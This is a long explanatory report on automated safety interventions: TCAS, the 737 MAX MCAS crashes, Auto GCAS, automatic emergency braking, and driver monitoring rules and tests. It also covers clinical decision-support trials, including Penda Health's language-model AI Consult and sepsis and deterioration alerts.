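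The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the global rules, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol allows exceptions only for fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

TCAS would count as an interruption in the table of levels, since it only issues instructions. But pilots have a duty to obey those instructions, which gives the system something close to the final say. An organisation therefore has to decide both what its software can do and what people must do after an alert.

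### When the software was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support the opposite conclusion. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing intended it to make the plane handle like earlier 737s in certain conditions, but in effect it corrected the pilots' flying without asking them. It used only one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

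On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could bring the nose back up with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

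The pilots could also cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The Ethiopian crew did this, but it did not give them back control. They then had to adjust the tail by hand with a wheel, which they couldn't turn because the plane was flying so fast. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before US regulators let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if their readings disagree. MCAS can now act only once for each high-angle event, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column.

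At Überlingen, the crew followed an air traffic controller who had less information than the collision-avoidance system. On the 737 MAX, the pilots had better information than the software. Neither case supports a general rule in favour of people or machines. The final say should go to whichever has the better information for a given decision, and someone has to settle this beforehand, because a crew with seconds left cannot work it out.

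### Pulling up and braking

The US Air Force lets software take over a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground. Pilots can lose track of which way is up, and hard turns can make them lose consciousness. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the jet's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the jet up if a crash is imminent. Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. According to Air Combat Command, one design rule is that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a crash into the ground.

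Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither count includes needless pull-ups. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

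Automatic emergency braking does a similar job for ordinary drivers. The EU has required it in newly registered cars since July 2024, Betschinske and Peters (2025) note in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. They built a simple version, with thresholds from an early commercial system, that brakes moderately when a collision is less than 1.6 seconds away and fully at 0.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, those times correspond to distances of about 22 metres and 8 metres, so a driver who is looking elsewhere has little chance of reacting in time.

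The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often, and crashes of this kind involving moderate or worse injuries were 55% less common. Newer versions did better than older ones. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only 8.5%. *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports a 50% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead, using a separate method based on mileage.

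These figures cannot show how much automatic braking adds to a warning, because every car that had it also had a collision warning. Lane systems allow a rough comparison. Cars that only warned the driver about drifting out of lane did not run off the road significantly less often. Cars that could also steer back had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. PARTS knew which cars had the equipment but not whether it was on, so the warnings may have seemed ineffective partly because some drivers had switched them off.

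Needless braking can cause a crash because the driver behind may not stop in time. NHTSA has investigated an estimated 295,125 Hondas after 475 reports of unexpected braking, which included three crashes and eight injuries. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through one possible safety target, under which unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The target is cautious because most needless braking does not end in a collision.

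The Chinese carmaker Li Auto tested a trained braking model in shadow mode before letting it brake. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers checked every trigger over the first 10 million km and found more than 100 correct ones for each false one. Li Auto then turned the braking on in hundreds of thousands of cars. Over more than a billion km, the cars drove 35% further per accident than with the older fixed rules. The company did not publish the accident counts, so it is hard to tell how certain this figure is.

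By the precision rule, if the system brakes correctly 100 times for every false trigger, braking is worthwhile unless a needless stop is at least 100 times as harmful as leaving a real danger to the driver. But the ratio depends on what counts as a correct trigger. Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in use: the driver would have expected the braking, the situation was dangerous, or a crash would otherwise have happened. A trigger can easily meet the second definition but not the third, because many drivers in dangerous situations brake in time on their own.

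Twenty carmakers have now met a voluntary US pledge to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their new light vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge is undemanding, since a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test. The federal standard, which has yet to take effect, is much stricter and covers pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

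On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline for that standard from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false braking. A safety campaign group quoted in Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

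### When a machine should act alone

The case for letting a machine act alone is strongest when a person has no time to respond. Most drivers and pilots heading for a collision correct themselves, so a system that waits until the last moment will step in needlessly less often than one that acts early. But by then it is too late to prevent some collisions. Emergency braking systems reduce this problem by warning first, then braking gently, then braking hard.

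Precision has to be high in the conditions where the system will act. A braking system that is reliable in daylight may not be reliable at night, and an average over all driving would hide the difference. The designer can limit the system's power where its precision is low, for instance by letting it warn but not brake at night.

The system's actions should be brief and easy to reverse. A car that brakes for no reason can usually drive on a second later. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted in short bursts, but their effects added up, so the limit has to apply to the total effect as well as to each action.

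Requiring two independent sensors to agree before a machine acts protects against a false reading, but the machine misses more real dangers. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks and detects 95% of real dangers. If their errors are unrelated, requiring agreement reduces false alarms to one in a million checks and detection to about 90%. This is worthwhile when a person can still act if the machine does nothing. Two sensors of the same type may fail together, for example when both ice up, and then the second adds much less protection.

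People also need a way to switch the machine off that will work when they need it, and practice in using it. The switch is for malfunctions. If crews used it whenever they disagreed with TCAS, they would bring back the problem that caused the Überlingen collision.

Few decisions in hospitals or offices meet the first of these conditions. A doctor can usually wait a few minutes for a pharmacist's answer, so the software normally needs no more power than to block a decision and provide a fast route to a second person.

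## Cameras that watch drivers

Software that detects an inattentive driver has to regain their attention or act on the car. In 2023, US authorities counted 3,275 deaths in crashes involving a distracted driver and 633 in crashes involving a drowsy one. Distraction and drowsiness are hard to confirm after a crash. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) cites estimates that put the real total at about 16,000 deaths a year.

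### From the camera to the brakes

A driver monitoring system usually has an infrared camera near the dashboard so that it works in the dark. Software finds the driver's face in the image and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. It also measures how often the eyelids close and for how long.

The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver turns their head, and in a "lizard" movement they mainly move their eyes. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone on their lap.

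Sensors in the steering wheel detect whether the driver's hands are on it. Some respond to touch. Others measure turning force, so they can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it.

A timer runs while the driver looks away from the road. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, a car that earns full points responds like this to a driver who keeps looking at the central screen:

1. Within one second, the car makes its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive, so that it would act at least 0.2 seconds sooner. At 100 km/h, that is worth 5.6 metres.
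2. After three to four seconds, the car shows a warning and adds a sound or a vibration.
3. If the driver does not look back at the road within another three seconds, the system can class them as unresponsive. The car then takes over the steering and speed, and slows to a stop or to below 10 km/h.

The first step is a sensible way to use weak evidence. Drivers would find a warning after every one-second glance very annoying, but they are unlikely to notice a small change in when the brakes would act. Euro NCAP applies the same idea to mirrors, which drivers are supposed to check. It awards points to a car for becoming more sensitive during a long look at a mirror, but none for warning the driver about the look.

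### What the camera misses

The EU's distraction rule, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), covers only long visual distraction because the Commission wanted requirements that existing technology could meet. It left repeated short glances and cognitive distraction, which a camera cannot directly detect, for further rules due by July 2027.

The EU rule also leaves out some visual distraction. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car to warn only about looking down, towards places such as the lap, the footwell or the central screen. The car need not warn a driver who stares out of a side window, or one who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one, even though the second driver's eyes are off the road three quarters of the time. Euro NCAP's protocol covers the second case because it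 also counts glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30.

Some drivers are harder to monitor than others. The EU's spot checks can use a single test driver with no glasses, hat or beard, although carmakers must also show that their systems work for a declared range of drivers. Euro NCAP expects a system to work for ages 16 to 80, all skin tones, narrow and wide eye openings, face masks and long beards. If very dark sunglasses block the camera, the car only has to tell the driver within ten seconds that monitoring isn't working.

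### What regulators and rating programmes require

The EU has separate rules for drowsiness and distraction. The drowsiness rule lets carmakers use steering patterns instead of a camera, according to the summary in *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS* by Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards on assisted driving. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) gives the time limits used in the ratings and the first results.

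| Scheme | Status | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness warning | New models from July 2022, all new vehicles from July 2024 | "Sleepy, some effort to keep awake" (8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale), once the car has reached 70 km/h | Visual and audible warning |
| EU distraction warning | New models from July 2024, all new vehicles from July 2026 | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more | Visual warning plus sound or vibration |
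| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but needed for five stars since January 2026 | Looking away for 3 to 4 seconds, or for 10 seconds in any 30; eyes closed for a second or more | Warning and earlier intervention; emergency stop if the driver is unresponsive |
| IIHS | Voluntary rating of assisted driving since March 2024 | Eyes off the road or hands not ready to steer | Two types of alert within 10 seconds; a third type or slowing by 20 seconds; slowing by 35 seconds |

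In the 3.5 seconds that the EU's distraction rule allows, a car travels 49 metres at 50 km/h and 117 metres at 120 km/h. The limit can be extended by 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a proposal based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

EU rules let carmakers switch off the distraction warning during assisted driving if the assistance has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The 3.5-second limit may therefore not apply when the driver is supervising the automation.

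Drivers can turn off the EU warning, but it turns back on when they next start the car. Euro NCAP goes further and gives no monitoring points if a single quick push of a button turns the system off. It does let a car silence distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car keeps adjusting its braking. This reduces annoyance while keeping some of the protection.

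To protect privacy, the EU rule forbids the distraction system from identifying the driver and lets it keep only the data it needs to work. Some still object, as the title of Reason's *European cars are spying on their drivers* (2026) shows.

### How carmakers did in the IIHS test

IIHS tries to fool each system. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes how testers cover the camera with foil, drape thin cloth over the driver's face, have the driver hold a phone-sized foam block, and strap a weight to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. They normally run each test three times and count the worst result.

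Of the first 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None met all the requirements for monitoring the driver.

| Carmaker | Rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexus | One acceptable, one poor | The better system gave alerts after 4 seconds and began slowing after 16; the other took no emergency action |
| GM | Marginal | The only system to meet every emergency requirement |
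| Nissan | One marginal, one poor | The hands-on system gave alerts after about 6 seconds, but a third type only after about 21 |
| Ford | Both poor | Came closest on monitoring, but missed hands holding an object |
| Tesla | Both poor | Full Self-Driving nearly met the alert limits |
| BMW | Poor | No reaction to a covered camera or face |
| Mercedes-Benz | Poor | No driver-monitoring camera |
| Genesis | Both poor | No emergency action |
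| Volvo | Poor | Assistance stayed on when the driver switched off lane departure prevention |

Seven systems did not give two types of alert within 15 seconds. At the usual test-track speed of 72 km/h, a car travels 300 metres in that time. Carmakers were already changing their software in March 2024, when the ratings were made, so the results are a poor guide to what a particular car does now. But four systems met every requirement for alert timing, which shows that good alerts were possible with the technology of the time.

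### Why US rules on impaired driving have stalled

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that prevents drunk and impaired driving. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (NHTSA, 2024) explained that it was still hard to tell alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart and to avoid false alarms. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule (Hoodline, 2026). A month later NHTSA told Congress that it knew of no technology "anywhere close" to accurate enough, as quoted by the Dallas Express. There was still no regulation in October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

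Fix also reports NHTSA's warning that a system with 99.9% accuracy could still make millions of mistakes a year. Suppose one trip in 1,000 has a drunk driver, and the system is right 99.9% of the time about both drunk and sober drivers. It would stop one sober driver for every drunk one. Stopping a drunk driver may be worth stopping a sober one, but some of the sober drivers will be trying to reach a hospital or get away from danger.

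A less drastic response would need less accuracy. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs, but the car responds by making its braking and lane-keeping more sensitive, and the driver can carry on. Wrongly flagging a sober driver would therefore do little harm, but a drunk driver would still be on the road, though in a car that brakes sooner.

### How drivers adapt to the reminders

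IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave 14 people who had never used assisted driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system judged attention only by turning force on the steering wheel, so the results apply more to wheel sensors than to cameras. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In around half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough.

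Most drivers nudged the wheel within about three seconds, which stopped the warning. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended with the driver locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip, and one driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts.

Between the first and fourth weeks, escalations per mile fell by 64%, but first-stage reminders rose by 26%. Around each reminder, the drivers spent more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once a warning stopped. They had learned how to keep the warnings from escalating, and a carmaker that tracked only escalations would have wrongly concluded that they were becoming more attentive.

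The second study followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system required hands on the wheel. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, and was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

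Both samples are small, and a camera that tracks gaze is harder to satisfy than a wheel sensor. Still, drivers can learn the timing of any fixed limit, including one on glances. (A later section covers how people in other jobs adapt to being checked.)

### Annoyance and switching off

Subaru's DriverFocus camera also monitors drivers during ordinary driving. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners in September 2024; 87% said they kept it on for all or most of their drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car. However, only 1.7% of the 200,000 owners invited completed the survey, and most respondents were men over 60. People who dislike the system may have been less likely to answer, so 87% is probably not a reliable estimate for all owners.

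Among drivers who used the system, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 28% had received ten or more. Many reported false alarms, most often while changing lanes (52%) or using the navigation, radio or climate controls (37%). Some of these alerts were probably correct, so a driver's opinion is a weak test of whether an alert was false. Drivers look away from the road to adjust the radio, and many of those changing lanes had presumably not signalled, since the system suppresses alerts when the turn signal is on.

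Drowsiness alerts were rarer, and 81% of the drivers who had received one said they had been alerted when they weren't drowsy. But 12% said an alert had come when they were about to fall asleep. Since falling asleep at the wheel can kill, a low share of useful alerts may be acceptable.

Among the 4% of drivers who had turned monitoring off in their personal settings, the most common reason was too many alerts. These may be the people who need it most, since distracted drivers get more alerts. Subaru's camera also recognises faces, so the car can restore a driver's seat position and automatically switch monitoring off again for someone who has turned it off before. EU rules don't allow this for the distraction warning, because they ban identification and require the warning to restart with every trip. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests starting with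 a gentle vibration and adding sound only if the driver stays distracted.

### Fewer alerts or fewer crashes?

Fitzharris and colleagues review three trials with professional drivers:

- In Ireland, 373 drivers of vans and other light commercial vehicles made about a million trips over 22 months. Warnings cut distraction events by more than half for half of the drivers, but had little effect on phone use or tired driving.
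- In fleets of heavy vehicles, warnings in the cab cut fatigue events by 66%, and adding real-time feedback raised this to 95%.
- In a controlled Australian trial, 21 drivers spent four weeks with the alarms on or off. Fatigue events were 55% lower with alarms, and hard braking was 48% lower.

These results show changes in drivers' behaviour, not in crashes. When the same equipment warns drivers and counts the events, a fall in events could mean that drivers are paying more attention or that they have learned to avoid triggering it. The drop in hard braking is more convincing because drivers can't achieve it just by satisfying a camera, but it was measured in only 21 people.

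The same paper projects the benefits of cars that meet the Euro NCAP protocol. In-depth investigations of 393 serious crashes in the Australian state of Victoria found that distraction or drowsiness contributed to 39.3% of them, after weighting. Fitzharris and colleagues assume that monitoring, warnings and earlier intervention would prevent 70% of such crashes or limit the injuries to minor ones. On that assumption, the technology would spare 39,954 people in Victoria a serious injury over 30 years, and its benefits would be worth 21.8 times the cost of the equipment.

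Fitzharris and colleagues acknowledge that no field trial supports the 70%. They based it partly on studies in which warnings reduced distraction and fatigue events by 50% to 66%, but crashes need not fall by the same proportion. One co-author, who supplied the cost estimates, works for Seeing Machines, a company that sells these systems. The case for fitting them doesn't depend on the 70%, because benefits in the model rise in proportion to effectiveness. At about A$117 per car, the equipment would pay for itself if it worked in just over 3% of these crashes. Nobody has yet shown that the full combination is even that effective.

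Crash records for assisted driving show how easily such a comparison can mislead. IIHS (2024) describes a study in which Nissan Rogues with assisted driving and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes than cars without either. The apparent benefit of assisted driving was just as large on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it. The equipped cars were also more likely to have better headlights, and the difference in crashes was greatest in the dark. A study of driver cameras would face the same problem, because carmakers often sell the cameras in a package with other safety equipment.

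### Does the camera make a driver a good supervisor?

To supervise assisted driving well, a driver has to watch the road, understand what the car is about to do, notice when that is wrong and take over in time. A camera checks whether the driver is watching the road and, with a wheel sensor, whether their hands are free to take over. It can catch a driver who is asleep or reading a phone and so cannot supervise at all. The evidence does not show that it improves drivers' understanding or judgment. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers trained to nudge the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

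Giving drivers more to do may help in cases where monitoring them cannot. The IIHS gives higher ratings to cars in which the driver starts or confirms every lane change and can steer within the lane without switching off the assistance. GM's Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements for a driver who stops responding, but it gives an attentive driver little reason to stay involved, because it changes lanes without any input from the driver and switches off lane centring when the driver steers.

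The evidence lacks a direct measure of how well ordinary drivers catch the automation's mistakes. Alert counts don't measure this, and neither do the IIHS tests, in which an employee pretends to be distracted. A carmaker could measure it by recording how often the automation makes an error that needs correcting, how often the driver corrects it, and how quickly. If drivers react late even when their eyes are on the road, alerting them sooner when they look away will not fix the problem.

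## Checks on clinicians' decisions

Clinicians record their decisions, so other doctors can review them and judge whether they were right. Researchers can also track what happens to the patients. The evidence on software that checks clinicians is therefore better than the evidence on driver cameras, and it includes several randomised trials. In many of these trials, the software improved the care that clinicians recorded, but few trials showed that patients did better.

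### How AI Consult checks a visit

AI Consult is the language-model check at Penda Health, the chain of Nairobi clinics described earlier. It runs whenever a clinician moves on from one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and responds in green, yellow or red, with a reason and a suggested action. Only a red response interrupts the clinician, who can still disregard it. The model receives the notes, Penda's protocols and a summary of clinical guidelines.

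Penda instructs the model to use red only for problems that are very likely or very harmful. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians' feedback during the first month also helped Penda stop the model from recommending tests that Penda's clinics did not offer.

In testing, some excess alerts came from how checks were triggered, not from the alert threshold. Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, so it triggered another check on a note the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert. Engineers fixed this by excluding acknowledgements from the triggers. Someone who looked only at the number of alerts might have made the model more lenient instead and lost some useful warnings.

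### Visits left in red

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran in shadow mode for the other half. OpenAI paid for the study, which covered 39,849 visits.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was red. Fixing the problem triggers a new check, which will probably come back yellow or green. Penda used shadow mode to calculate the same share for clinicians who never saw the alerts, which showed how often they fixed such problems unprompted.

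At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Part of the problem was that responses had become slow once many clinicians were using the system at the same time. Penda sped up the software, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they compared with their peers. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software.

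Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians may have been practising better medicine, or they may have learned to write notes that the software was less likely to flag.

Both measures rely on the software's own judgment. As an independent check, 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (about 49%, compared with 57%). During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which could easily have been due to chance.

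Error rates this high suggest that the physicians had a strict or uncertain standard. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the physicians may have mistaken fuller notes for better care, since they saw only the notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. OpenAI also selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

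The ratings do show how much each colour can tell a clinician:

| Last response in the category | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Red is a useful warning, but a third of the treatment plans that ended on green still contained an error by the physicians' standard. The colour was no guide to errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was around 30% for all three colours.

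Penda's safety reports included one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, who could not see the several red alerts the software had recorded. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Korom and colleagues report that following the software's advice might have prevented both deaths. An organisation that uses shadow mode should therefore decide beforehand whether someone will watch for the most serious alerts and act on them.

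### The randomised trial

A randomised trial of AI Consult, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after that study ended. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

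The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment presumably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted result is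 compatible with an effect between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

The records did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 sampled visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no significant change in several decisions, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, treatment for high blood pressure and referrals for malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved very few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

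The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Advice can be safe and appropriate even when the original decision was fine, so the 91.8% is not the share of alerts that flagged a real problem.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if the panel disagreed with all 232 refusals, it also disagreed with at least 484 responses that followed some or all of the advice. Partial compliance was therefore a bigger problem than refusal, and counting only overrides would not have shown this.

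### How records can improve when outcomes do not

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if their treatment is imperfect. Suppose the first study was right that the tool prevents treatment errors in about 72 of every 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.9%. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a larger fall, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

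Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told the same programme about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Even if she had sent him home, he might well have had no treatment failure within 14 days.

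Patients' behaviour after a visit can be a misleading measure of care. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Some patients probably wanted a drug they did not need. In the trial, patients who were rightly refused an antibiotic might have been more likely to return and be counted as treatment failures.

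AI Consult lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may also come from the model's writing rather than from any change in what clinicians did. Because clinicians followed only a fifth of the red alerts in full, much of the good advice never reached patients. The trial may also have understated the tool's effect, because clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics and some in the comparison group may have learned from the tool during the earlier study.

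The trial suggests that a large effect on short-term treatment failure is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Running the model costs 4 cents per patient, so AI Consult could be worth having for better records and the occasional serious problem it catches, though a clinic probably wouldn't see noticeably fewer patients return unwell.

### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Alerts about medicines usually warn of a possible problem with an order that a doctor has just written, whereas sepsis software monitors the hospital record and alerts staff when a patient seems to have sepsis that they may not have recognised. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Deaths are much more common among these patients than in primary care, so it should be easier to detect an effect on outcomes. However, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis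 Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three of them measured results in real care.

An early sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records, shows the danger of skipping that step. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, many hospitals had installed it before independent researchers found that it identified 33% of patients with sepsis and that 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

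TREWS, a sepsis alert system, did much better at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that clinicians evaluated almost 90% of its alerts. Among sepsis patients it had flagged, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But all of these patients had an alert, so the result only compares fast responses with slow ones. Staff may respond faster when a case is clear or the ward is quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

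This problem can be worse in research on cardiac arrest alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 hospital patients with a high-risk alert. Patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours counted as guided by AI, and the rest as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would apparently count as usual care. Such cases would make the alert look effective even if responding to it did nothing. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a better test, a trial in which groups of patients switch to the alerts at different, randomly chosen times.

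Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have mostly found that the alerts made care faster or more complete. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial at a Thai hospital, where 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, which left little scope for saving lives. In another trial in the review, the system also notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 instead of 22.5). Notifying the pharmacist may have helped by giving a second person a reason to act, but the trial did not test the notification separately from the alert.

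*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a trial in which a language model judged sepsis care against an official American quality standard soon after the event and gave physicians feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with the standard was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial had 301 patients, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in deaths. As at Penda, feedback brought care closer to a standard but was not shown to benefit patients.

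Two larger efforts to predict deterioration of any kind had opposite results. The successful one, CONCERN, analyses how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses tend to check more often when they are worried. It uses these patterns to produce an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a 2025 trial across 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, NEJM Journal Watch reports. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The score probably helps because doctors often don't know when a nurse is worried.

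The unsuccessful trial used displays that tracked each patient's risk from continuous heart and breathing measurements. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) found that the displays, together with staff education, did not improve outcomes. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with a display, which removed those patients from the analysis, and they tended to move sicker patients to beds with one. They seem to have done this because they valued the displays, and it undermined the trial as a test of whether the displays worked.

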